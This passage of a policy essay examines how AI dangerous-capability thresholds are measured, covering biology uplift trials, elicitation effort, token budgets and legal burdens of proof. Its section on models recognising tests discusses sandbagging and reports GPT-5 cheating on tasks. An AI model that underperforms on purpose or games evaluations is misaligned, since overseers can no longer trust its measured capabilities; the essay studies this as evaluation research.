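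Anthropic's cut-offs are hard to apply to this trial. For the three core tasks together, 15 of the 77 people with AI would have had to succeed to exceed 2.8 times the success rate of people without AI, and 26 to reach five times. On the cell task, people without AI succeeded so often that no model could have produced a ratio above 1.8, so a company that tested only that task would find every model below the 2.8 cut-off.

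Two smaller laboratory trials add little certainty. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues gave a basic genetic engineering task to ten Los Alamos National Laboratory staff who had no laboratory experience. Those with ChatGPT did somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports a 2024 pilot with eight people, in which the company saw no sign of uplift. Everyone did surprisingly well, including the people without Claude, though the tasks were fairly basic.

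None of these trials covers the whole path to a biological weapon. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. Participants also did the tasks separately instead of carrying one product through to the end.

A modest effect on each step can produce a large effect overall. If a model makes each of three independent steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, all three together become about 2.7 times as likely to succeed. Real steps aren't independent, since a careful person tends to do well at all of them. And if nobody can complete one of the steps, the overall chance of success stays at zero however much the model helps with the others. When a trigger refers to "uplift" without specifying which steps it covers, the tester has to decide whether to use the 1.4-fold increase for a single step or the 2.7-fold increase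 for all three.

### What the help is compared with

Anthropic compares its models with the internet because that is the easiest alternative for an attacker to obtain. Comparing them with an earlier model can lead to a different verdict. Under the rubric that Deloitte used in 2025, the uplift over the internet was 1.53 times for the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 2.53 times for Opus 4, which makes Opus 4 about 1.65 times as helpful as Sonnet 3.7. If a law set the threshold at a doubling, Opus 4 would cross it when compared with the internet but not when compared with Sonnet 3.7.

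Developers often compare new models with old ones because it is quick. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes a relative capability assessment, in which a developer checks whether a new model scores lower than one it has already judged safe. That is reasonable for a weaker model, but over a series of small improvements, such comparisons hide the total gain. Anthropic mentions this "frog-boiling effect" in its results for Opus 4, which did about as well as its predecessor on a set of creative biology questions. Because of this effect, Anthropic treated the result as only weak evidence that Opus 4 was below the company's higher threshold.

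A baseline fixed in a past year, such as OpenAI's 2021, avoids this drift, but it is hard to reproduce, and a control group held to it will resemble real life less each year. Search engines now show AI-written summaries above their results, so "internet only" no longer describes what an ordinary person finds online. Hong and colleagues had to block chatbots and AI search features on the participants' devices and the laboratory's network to give the control group an internet without AI. Even so, four of the 76 people in that group said they had occasionally used AI tools, although excluding these four did not change the conclusions.

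Measured uplift also depends on what testers give the control group. In one task set by Zhang and colleagues, novices without AI scored 58% and novices with it scored 53%. Everyone had received the published paper that explained the underlying method, and the researchers suspect that this removed most of what the models could have contributed. Providing the paper assumed that an attacker would find it without AI, though even a determined attacker might never learn that it existed.

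### Who gets the help

OpenAI's 2024 trial compared two kinds of user directly, though it is now mainly of historical interest because it tested GPT-4. Fifty biologists with doctorates and 50 students worked on written tasks about creating a biological threat, some with GPT-4 and some with only the internet. Access to the model raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. If the pattern is real, a trigger that refers only to people with basic training would have left out the group that gained more.

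Either novices or trained people could gain more from AI. Novices have more to learn. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, AI raised novices' scores from 5% to 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about problems in virus laboratories. Virologists without AI scored 22%. On a molecular biology test, novices with AI scored 25%, still below the experts' 33%. But trained people can ask better questions and notice wrong answers. They also start closer to success, so a smaller proportional gain can add more risk. Doubling an expert's chance of success from 10% to 20% adds 10 percentage points, while multiplying a novice's 0.1% chance by five adds 0.4.

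Companies have started to test people with more training. On a virus reconstruction task in late 2025, biologists with doctorates did 1.97 times as well with Claude Opus 4.5 as with only the internet. In 2026 Anthropic ran further trials with Claude Mythos Preview. *CB Threat Models*, part of a third-party summary of the results, describes the participants as biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise. In a trial built around a catastrophic scenario, expert graders found no plan that was both highly uplifted by the model and credible enough to carry out. *RSP Evaluations*, from the same summary, reports that people in a virology trial averaged 4.3 critical errors with Mythos Preview, an improvement on the 6.6 averaged with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 but still enough for a plan to fail.

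Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons raises a different question, whether a model can replace a scarce specialist. Answering it requires comparing specialists with generalists, as well as people with and without a model. Anthropic reports such an exercise for Claude Mythos 5.1, also from 2026. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two were plant disease specialists and three were generalists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher on average, but the graders could not reliably tell which teams had a specialist, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

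That result suggests that the model largely made up for missing expertise, at least on a defensive task in agriculture. But every team had the model, so there was no control group to measure how much it contributed to the generalists' success. Seven of nine participants did think the task impossible without the model, but that is only their opinion. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold, citing among other things its weak ideas and the mistakes that only an expert would catch.

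Expert judgement varies too. The company asked specialists to rate the model's help from 0 to 4, where 0 means nothing useful beyond textbooks and 4 means rare insights that a world-leading expert could offer. The biologists' median was 2. Two of the chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and one gave it a 0. With panels this small, the rating can depend on whom the company invites.

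No trial described here models a state weapons programme. A state can hire virologists, so a model that merely matches them would save it time and money, whereas the same model might give a lone amateur an ability he could not get any other way. Writing for METR (2026), a co-author of the 2025 laboratory trial expects studies of expert teams to be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and there is no agreed measure of success for research that has never been done.

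### Why high test scores can go with small laboratory effects

Most evidence about biological capability comes from question sets, which cost little to rerun on each new model. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity group SecureBio, is one of the hardest. Its questions describe a laboratory problem, often with an image, and ask which of several statements about it are true. An answer counts only if it includes every true statement and no false ones. Someone guessing blindly at five statements would get them all right about 3% of the time, so Zhang and colleagues' novices, who scored 5% without AI, did little better than chance.

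Expert virologists average about 22% on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 44% in 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview scored 57% in 2026. o3 outscored most virologists on these written questions and was one of the models available to the novices in the laboratory trial, yet 73 of 77 failed to complete the core tasks.

Part of the explanation is that the questions in a written test are well posed. An expert has already noticed what went wrong, described it in the right terms and left out what doesn't matter. A novice whose cells are dying may not know which details to mention. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices also couldn't tell when an answer was wrong. In the DNA assembly task, the models often recommended incorrect sequences and materials. People with AI placed their first orders for materials sooner than people without it, but were about equally likely to order the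 right ones.

Novices can fail to draw on much of a model's ability even before they enter a laboratory. On the molecular biology test that Zhang and colleagues used, models working alone scored 49%, about twice the 25% scored by novices using models. Participants with AI generally deferred to its suggestions, but Zhang and colleagues conclude that they weren't getting the best the models could offer, and suggest that relying on the models too little may explain part of the gap. In the laboratory, two in five people with AI never uploaded a picture of their work, though heavier users of the models did no better at growing cells. How much skilled prompting could improve these results is a question about test effort, which affects scores of every kind.

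Some skills are also easier to show than to describe, and both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The main outcome was all or nothing, so a person who got through most of the work faster with AI's help counted the same as one who never started.

The written tests are also sometimes inconsistent with each other. Anthropic set a separate cut-off for each of its biological tests of Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

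| Test | Cut-off | Result for Opus 4 | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Experts' average, 22.1% | Above it, as were earlier models | Yes |
| Four parts of LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions | Human level on all four | Reached on three; far below on reading figures | No |
| 33 questions on biological weapons | At least expert level on more than 80% | Better than experts on 17 | No |
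| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out concern; above 80% confirms it | 83% | Yes |
| Long virology task 2 | As above | 72% | In between |
| Planning trial | Up to 2.8 times acceptable; five times or more a significant added risk | 2.53 times | No |

Opus 4 would have been over the threshold if crossing any one of these cut-offs were enough, but well under it if a model had to cross all of them. Anthropic instead weighed the results together. It had clear cut-offs for single tests but no stated method for combining them.

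### The dispute over company tests

Critics argue that tests like these reveal little about whether anyone could build a weapon. Ho and Berg reviewed the biological tests of eight AI companies in June 2025 and concluded that the tests gave no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. Automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven companies, Anthropic, with running a trial with people.

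Some question sets are further from the real task than others. In one part of LAB-Bench, the model must find an error inserted into published laboratory instructions. Ho and Berg object that an attacker could simply read the correct instructions. They compare another set, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, to a science quiz. That set is meant partly to help developers remove hazardous knowledge from models, which doesn't require the questions to resemble practical work. Ho and Berg think more highly of the Virology Capabilities Test because its questions cover problems that arise in practice, including knowledge that scientists seldom write down.

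Sceptics mainly object that building a weapon takes practical skill and a well-equipped laboratory, and that written tests measure neither. Trials of written plans have the same gap. Anthropic acknowledges that its planning trial is a substantially weaker proxy for the real thing, and it has said that its best estimates of real-world uplift depend on a probabilistic model.

Defenders reply partly with trial results. In Anthropic's 2024 pilot, people without AI did well at basic laboratory work, and in the much larger 2025 trial, more than half of the novices without AI kept human cells alive through every stage of the task. Hong and colleagues had expected that task to be hard because scientists usually learn it from a mentor. Manual skill may therefore be a weaker barrier than the sceptics believe, at least for some steps. Ho and Berg also note that many people already have access to a suitable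 laboratory, and Anthropic adds that DNA synthesis is getting cheaper and standard kits are easy to buy.

But if novices can do part of the work without AI, AI accounts for less of their success. This finding should alarm a regulator worried about biological attacks in general, because it suggests that an attack is more feasible. If anything, though, it weakens the case that a particular model provides "meaningful uplift."

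A stronger defence of question sets is that a low score is good evidence of low risk, because a model that can't answer basic questions about viruses is unlikely to help anyone grow one. A high score could mean either that the model is dangerous or that the test was too easy. Question sets were useful while models did badly on them, but by mid-2025 models had outscored experts on most public sets, and a test that every new model passes can't distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones. Ho and Berg therefore thought Anthropic was right to take precautions with Opus 4, even though they considered the evidence of danger weak.

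Secrecy makes the dispute harder to settle. Anthropic didn't publish the rubric for its planning trial, and it withholds some results because they could help an attacker. That is a fair reason to hide the content of a weapons plan, but it doesn't explain why the company left out something as harmless as the highest possible mark, an omission Ho and Berg complain about. They also note that developers have an incentive to test lightly, because a finding of danger brings extra work, and suggest that outside testers may deserve more trust.

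Laboratory trials could answer the physical objection, but they are slow. According to METR, the 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, during which four new frontier models came out. A good question set costs a similar amount, so the delay is the bigger problem, because companies have at most a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR therefore proposes running laboratory trials about every six months, covering several models at once, and using them to check what the quicker tests can predict. Until the next trial, a model might be on sale with weaker safeguards than it needs. METR accepts that risk only where the stakes are tolerable and the developer can tighten the safeguards later, which rules out models anyone can download.

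The laboratory trial is the best available evidence on how much mid-2025 models help novices, and it makes a very large effect unlikely. It is much weaker evidence about people with laboratory experience, or about the models of late 2026, which score higher on every written test given to both generations.

### How much help would change the risk

Even a perfect trial wouldn't show how large an effect is "meaningful", because that depends on what happens outside the laboratory. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues tried to connect the trial's results to the danger to the public by asking 77 people to forecast both. The group consisted of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions).

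Most of them expected far more uplift than the trial found. Their median forecast was that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. The virologists, who knew the work best, made the forecasts furthest from the actual figures, at 30% without AI and 40% with it. This result is discouraging for any company whose threshold depends on experts judging whether a model "could significantly help" a novice.

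The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a very large disease outbreak in 2028. Parry and colleagues defined such an outbreak as one that kills at least 100,000 people or does a trillion dollars of damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% after the forecasters saw the trial's results.

They then considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 5% of novices succeeded without AI and 25% with it. Given that result, their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose to 0.7%, so a fivefold increase in laboratory success roughly doubled the estimated risk. If half of the novices succeeded, the median was 1.3%.

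Regulators could use those figures to put a number on "meaningful". Raising the share of novices who succeed in the laboratory from 5% to 25% adds 0.4 percentage points of risk, and raising it from 5% to 50% adds one point. In both cases each extra point of success adds about 0.02 points of risk, which favours a cut-off stated in points over one stated as a ratio. If a government decided that AI may add at most one in a thousand to the yearly chance of such an outbreak, the cut-off would be a gain of about five points, for instance from 5% of novices succeeding to 10%.

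A trial would need several hundred people in each group to detect a gain that small with reasonable confidence. Hong and colleagues had fewer than 80 per group. The forecasts are even less precise. In the first survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the outbreak risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high. Their answers moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's estimates.

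## How test effort changes the measured capability

Two teams can run the same model on the same tasks, mark the answers honestly and still report very different abilities if one team gives the model more time, better tools or more attempts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measured this effect on computer security tasks by limiting the number of tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) in each attempt. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, frontier models could complete tasks that take a skilled person about two hours, with an 80% success rate. With a cap of 50 million, the estimate rises to about 14 hours. If a law imposed a duty on any model that could complete eight-hour tasks, the choice of cap would decide whether the law covered these models.

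### Why a score is a lower bound

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability in a test. Testers usually try several methods and report the best result, so trying more methods can raise the reported score but can't lower it. If three methods produce scores of 20%, 35% and 40%, the testers report 40%. A fourth method that produces 55% would raise the reported score to 55%, while one that produces 30% would leave it at 40%. Nobody can try every method, so the best score so far is a lower bound on what the model can do. The elicitation gap is the difference between that score and what a determined user could get out of the model.

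A lower bound on a model's capability is enough to show that it has crossed a threshold, but a developer needs an upper bound to show that it hasn't. A test can't supply an upper bound without a further argument that nobody else would get much better results from the model. OpenAI accepts in its *Preparedness Framework* that a single round of testing gives "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". The newsletter AI Lab Watch replied, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, that the whole point of the tests is to put an upper bound on capabilities.

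The argument also assumes that each score is accurate. Testers who try twenty methods and report the best one will sometimes report a lucky run. METR (2026) estimates how long a task each model can complete, with an error of about a factor of two in each direction. Changing the tasks can also raise or lower a score. When METR re-estimated the same models on an updated set of tasks, the estimates for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

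These errors can overstate or understate a model's capability, whereas too little test effort can only understate it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), most AI risk evaluations tend to underestimate worst-case risks.

### Prompts, tools and agent software

The gap was already large in 2023. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed techniques that improve a model after its main training. To express the gains in a common unit, they estimated how much more training compute a model would have needed to reach the same score without the technique. If it would have needed five times as much, the technique had a "compute-equivalent gain" of five.

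Most of the techniques scored more than five on this measure, and some scored more than twenty. Prompting a model to reason step by step scored more than nine on many tests and required no extra training. Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, outscored GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. When a technique did require extra training, it typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training run, so people without the money to build a frontier model could still afford to improve one. Davidson and colleagues worked from other researchers' published results and did not have high confidence in any single estimate.

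Those figures are out of date. Frontier models now routinely reason step by step and use tools, so a tester gains less by adding these techniques. More recent evidence suggests that elaborate agent software, the program that lets a model act, see the result and try again, sometimes adds nothing. METR (2026) compared its own simple software with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI tuned for their own models. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of statistical resamples, which is no better than chance. With GPT-5, Codex came out ahead in only 14.5%. Quadrupling the token budget for Opus 4.5 barely changed its result.

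METR's comparison is evidence against assuming that every test hides a large gap, but it doesn't rule out better software. The researcher thought small changes to Claude Code might help moderately, and both products normally have a human user checking their work.

### More attempts

Suppose a model solves a task on one attempt in ten. With five independent attempts, it will succeed at least once 41% of the time, and with twelve attempts, 72% of the time. A developer could report any of these figures as the model's success rate. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) shows how much the number of attempts varies. Anthropic reported results over five attempts on long virology tasks, OpenAI over twelve on security challenges, and Google DeepMind over ten to fifty on its security tests.

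The larger figures are fair only if an attacker could tell which attempt succeeded. A hacker can usually see at once whether an attack has broken into a system. Someone growing a virus might work for weeks before learning which of five sets of instructions was right, and could run out of materials first.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of feedback on models' scores. Models could submit several answers to each question in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and got credit if any was correct. Scores rose by 25 points from the first submission when the testers told the model whether each answer was right, and by nine points when they didn't. Even the nine-point gain depends on someone picking out the right answer afterwards. When the testers counted only the first or the last answer, scores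 fell on most of the paper's tests, because models sometimes found a correct answer and then abandoned it.

### More computing at run time

McFadyen and colleagues also gave six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, far more tokens than evaluators usually allow.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
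| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains have margins of error almost as wide as the gains, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. Scores on the software tests rose little, partly because evaluators already allow generous budgets for them. But on HealthBench, more than 600 times the usual budget made almost no difference. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, such as by running code or trying an attack.

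Security tasks fit that description, and success on them depends heavily on the token budget. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports tests that AISI ran alongside Irregular, another evaluator of AI cyber capabilities. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. In an example AISI gives, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, enough to cross a threshold. That is a little over five percentage points per doubling, so if a law set its cut-off at 20%, the model would cross it at around 14 million tokens.

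An ordinary criminal could afford a budget of that size. An attempt with 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60. Evaluators pay far more in total because they have to run many tasks several times each.

A low token cap also skews the results because it cuts off the longest tasks first, and these resemble a serious attack more closely than short ones do. AISI found that the tokens a model needs grow roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. One of AISI's tests, The Last Ones, is a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model AISI tested could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

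Newer models make better use of large token budgets, so testers who keep the same cap from year to year may underestimate each generation's capability by more than the last. For models released over roughly the past year, AISI estimated that progress on security tasks was about 60% faster with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

A larger token budget can't reveal more ability on a test that a model already passes. AISI reports that two models from 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than its earlier trend predicted and succeeded on nearly all of the longest tasks in its security set, even with 2.5 million tokens. The longest task in that set takes a person 12 hours, so AISI's estimate of 14 hours is beyond the range it tested.

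### Further training and refusals

Anyone who has a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can train it further on a narrow subject. A developer that plans to publish the weights needs to include this kind of training in its tests, because attackers will be able to do it. Outside testers often can't train the model themselves. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that companies often give outside testers limited access, little information and not much time. A tester who can only send the model questions and read its answers can't measure what a week of extra training would add.

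Safeguards left on during a test can lower a model's score. Suppose a model could answer 70 of 100 questions about dangerous pathogens but refuses to answer 40 of those 70. It will score 30%, the same as a much weaker model that answers everything it can. If a user later finds a way round the refusals, the other 40 answers become available at once. The Frontier Model Forum lists checking for refusals among good practices when a model scores low. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic reported testing "helpful-only" versions, which have not been trained to refuse, for chemical and biological risks. OpenAI also used such versions but did not specify in which tests.

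Small shortfalls in several of these areas can combine into a large one. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) illustrates this with nine aspects of a test, such as tools and reasoning settings. If each one captures 95% of the model's ability and the effects are independent, the test captures 63% overall. At 90% each, it captures 39%. In practice the effects overlap, and a large computing budget can make up for weak software, so the real loss may be smaller.

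Gringras and Salahshoor also found that only 21% of full papers on models with a reasoning mode disclosed whether the testers had switched it on. Readers of the rest can't tell whether a low score reflects the model or its settings.

### When a model recognises the test

All the methods described so far assume that the model is trying. But a model may detect that it is being tested and do worse than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. More attempts and more computing power may not raise its score, and testers could mistake that flat score for the limit of the model's ability.

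There is less evidence on how often this happens than on token budgets. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an evaluation of GPT-5 before its release, in which an AI system reviewed the model's written reasoning. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. It drew some confidence from OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions, so the finding depended partly on the developer's word. METR's later trial with Codex weakly supports the same conclusion. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 offered to do more work for a user who didn't exist, and the researcher suspected that the model hadn't realised it was in an automated evaluation.

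Both observations concern a single model from 2025, and neither gives a rate. METR expected to need considerable further work to extend its approach as models became more capable. The same review found many cases of GPT-5 cheating on tasks. Cheating can make a score too high, so reading the runs can correct a result upward or downward.

### One model, three scores

Suppose a statute imposes duties on any model that "can complete 50% or more" of a named set of 100 security tasks, and three teams test the same model.

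| Effort | What the team does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Tests the model as customers receive it, with one attempt and 2 million tokens per task | 30% |
| Medium | Removes refusals, adds tools and allows 10 million tokens | 45% |
| High | Adds a week of further training, five attempts and 50 million tokens | 58% |

On the ordinary meaning of "can", the model has crossed the threshold, because one team got it to complete 58 tasks. The two lower scores don't contradict that result, since those teams tried less hard. But if only the first two teams had tested the model, it would have appeared to fall below the threshold, and the developer could have believed in good faith that the law didn't apply.

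A different wording would give a different answer. If the duty depends on the score "in the developer's own evaluation", a developer can avoid it by stopping at medium effort, which gives it a reason to stop there. If the statute specifies the medium protocol, the duty doesn't apply to the model, whatever score anyone else gets. That gives the developer certainty but exposes the public to an ability that the third team has already demonstrated.

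The statute could also set the test effort according to the type of attacker the legislature is worried about. McFadyen and colleagues observe that results at large budgets are informative about well-resourced actors, and results at small budgets about people with fewer resources. For amateurs, the medium score may be relevant, because few of them could carry out a week of specialised training. For organised criminals, 58% is more realistic. But an amateur could download a model that somebody else has already trained, which would make the high score relevant to both groups.

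A score of 58% on 100 tasks has a margin of error of about ten points either side, so the model's underlying success rate could be slightly below the 50% line. If the third team tried many set-ups and reported the best, it should test that set-up again on fresh tasks before anyone relies on the result.

### Better tools after release

Now suppose the model scores 42% at release, in the best test anyone could have run at the time. Eight months later, a volunteer publishes free agent software that raises the score to 55%. If the duty applies to any model that can reach 50%, the company is now in breach, even though it hasn't changed the model. If the duty depends only on a test before release, it never applies, although the danger is the same as if the model had scored 55% from the start.

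Retesting duties deal with part of this problem. AI developers can sign the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code requires signatories to report their risk assessment for each covered model to the European AI Office, and to update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for the model's safety has been materially undermined. The Code's examples include further training, access to additional tools, more computing at run time and better evaluation methods. If a developer's own change to the model triggers an update, the developer must finish a full new assessment before releasing the changed version. It must also provide an updated report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market.

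The six-month deadline is a rule, but one of its exceptions is harder to apply. A developer need not update the report if the model's capabilities have not changed since the last one. The developer can hardly know this without retesting the model with current tools, which is much of the work the exception would save. In the Code's examples, additional tools can change the model's capabilities or the means available to it. This counts against an argument that a developer might make, that new outside software changes what people do with a model and not the model itself.

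The developer may not hear about the new software either. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) distinguishes the company that trains a model from the companies that run it, the people who use it, and those who retrain it or build software around it. Any of them can raise its performance after release. The Code requires developers to monitor their models on the market, and suggests software repositories and public forums as places to look.

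OpenAI's framework sets no fixed interval for reassessing its evaluations. The company commits to following changes in elicitation techniques and reassessing "as needed". The GPT-5 system card, OpenAI's published report on that model's tests, covers a version that runs several lines of reasoning in parallel. OpenAI treated the ordinary version's results as strong proxies for this version's and did not rerun most of the safety tests. It did rerun the biological tests, because the model was already near the High threshold in that area. This is a sensible way to ration effort, provided the first results are accurate enough to show which thresholds the model is near.

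Retesting also comes too late for models whose weights people have already downloaded. Davidson and colleagues suggested a safety buffer, under which protective measures begin below the capability level considered dangerous. With a ten-point buffer below the 50% cut-off, the model that scored 42% would have had safeguards from the day of release. The drawback is that the buffer would also require safeguards for some models that nobody ever manages to push past 50%.

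The EU Code requires such a margin to account for both weak elicitation and improvements after the assessment, but specifies only that it be "appropriate". In AISI's example of a model that rises from 5% to 30% with a larger budget, a ten-point margin would have been far too small, while on HealthBench almost no margin would be needed.

### What "state of the art" requires

A duty to test a model is of little use if a developer can satisfy it with one careless attempt, so the EU Code and OpenAI's framework both cover the quality of the testing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's commitment in full. The company commits to testing with the strongest settings, a version of the model with "negligible" refusals, and the best agent software available at the time. It will also match the tests to the access attackers are likely to have, for instance by training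 the model further if it plans to release the weights.

An auditor could check the settings from the test records. OpenAI would have to define "negligible" with a number, but anyone can then count refusals. "Best" is much less definite. The two programs METR compared on Claude Opus 4.5 nearly tied, and the best program might differ for each kind of task.

The EU Code goes further in requiring signatories to use "at least state-of-the-art" elicitation methods, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the relevant appendix. These methods must minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model, which the Code defines to include detecting an evaluation and underperforming. They must also match the capabilities of potential attackers and the model's expected use. The appendix's examples include adjusting the computing budget, tools, prompts and further training, but the summary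 mentions no minimum for any of them.

It is uncertain whether a developer that ran its security tests in early 2026 with 2.5 million tokens per task met the "state of the art". In March, AISI and Irregular announced that recent models could make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than the field typically allowed. A regulator could later conclude that the developer's tests fell well short. The developer could reply that AISI used the same 2.5 million tokens in its own published trend, even after Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April, and that METR had just found almost no benefit from a larger budget on software tasks. But AISI had acknowledged that its cap might understate what models could do. Both sides would have a reasonable case, and someone would have to settle it after the event, as a court does when it decides what "reasonable care" required.

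The two parts of the EU duty can also conflict. State-of-the-art elicitation might involve specialised training and 50 million tokens per attempt. If the most likely attacker is an amateur with a consumer subscription, a test that matches that person's capabilities would use neither. A developer that ran the weaker test could claim to have followed the second part of the duty, while a regulator could accuse it of ignoring the first. The Code's preamble allows less advanced methods where they can conclusively rule out a risk, but a weak test can rarely do that because its score is only a lower bound on the model's capability.

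These duties therefore put a standard inside what might otherwise be a rule. Even if a statute names the tasks and sets a cut-off of 50%, a developer required to use "state-of-the-art elicitation" can't be sure which of its possible scores will count. Elicitation is also unusually hard to judge by professional custom. AISI calls it "part science, part craft" and says current methods are often inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of elicitation methods in the test reports of five of the eight developers it compared in 2025: Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

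The Code does at least require signatories to tell the AI Office how they elicited the model's abilities and how they scored each test, and to supply five or more random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A regulator could use these records to spot a low token cap or a refusal counted as a wrong answer. Over time it could also compare developers and learn what careful ones do.

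Official guidance could make "state of the art" more predictable. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document published on the website of Singapore's AI Safety Institute, explains step by step how to run automated tests, including experiments to find out which elicitation methods work. If regulators and courts treated following such a document as sufficient, the phrase would begin to work like Kaplow's example of a ban on "hazardous substances" where everyone knows that judges will follow a government study. A developer could read the document and know how much effort the law required. But NAAIMES (2026) covers only tests that a computer can mark, so it would not settle how much help to give the novices in a laboratory trial.

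## Acting when a threshold cannot be ruled out

A test score is only a lower bound on a model's ability, so a developer can test a model carefully and still not know whether it has crossed a threshold. A law has to specify what the developer must do in that case. If the law reads "A developer must apply safeguards if its model can help a novice make a biological weapon," the developer has no duty until someone shows that the model can give such help. If it instead reads "A developer must apply safeguards unless it has ruled out that its model can help a novice make a biological weapon," the threshold condition is the same, but the developer must apply safeguards until someone shows that the model can't help.

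### Moving the burden of proof

Suppose a regulator looks at ten models. The evidence shows that two have the ability and three lack it, and leaves the other five in doubt. The "if" wording covers two models, while the "unless" wording covers seven because it includes the five in doubt.

The wording also changes what a developer gains from testing. A weak test protects the developer under the "if" wording, because it probably won't find anything. Under the "unless" wording, the safeguards stay on after a weak test, so a developer that believes its model is harmless has a reason to test it well. A developer that wants to avoid the safeguards will instead argue for a low standard of proof, so that a handful of failed attempts to elicit the ability counts as ruling it out.

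Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the company's policy in 2025 required stronger safeguards if a model had reached a capability threshold, or if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was sufficiently far below one. This put the burden on Anthropic to show that a model did not need them. A commenter in an online discussion, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, read the 2024 version in a similar way, as requiring Anthropic's leaders to approve or reject a report making an affirmative case that the model did not cross the threshold. They still had to judge how far below the threshold was "sufficiently far".

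### What a run of failures shows

A model that fails 20 out of 20 independent attempts at a dangerous task in testing could still have a true success rate well above zero. A model with a 10% success rate would fail all 20 attempts about 12% of the time.

The usual measure of this uncertainty is the highest success rate that remains plausible given the result. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of 20 straight failures is (1 − *r*)²⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *r* is about 0.139, so the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 14%. The bound would fall below 5% only after 59 straight failures, and below 1% only after 299.

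Testers can easily run a short computer task 299 times, but they can't test that many people in a laboratory. The largest laboratory trial of novices had 153 participants across both groups. An attacker may also make many more attempts than the testers did.

Even the 14% figure assumes that the test closely matched a real attack. If all 20 attempts failed because the model lacked the same piece of information, they provide little more evidence than a single attempt, and a user who supplied that information might succeed at once. The bound also applies only to the prompts, tools and computing budget that the testers used. If a law requires developers to "rule out" an ability without stating a success rate and a level of confidence, they have to guess how many failed attempts are enough.

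### Weighing two mistakes

A developer unsure whether its model has crossed a threshold may apply unnecessary safeguards or omit necessary ones. Let *p* be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, *C* the loss from unnecessary safeguards and *L* the loss from a missed crossing. Applying the safeguards has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *C*, and omitting them has an expected loss of *p* × *L*. The developer should therefore apply them when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *L*).

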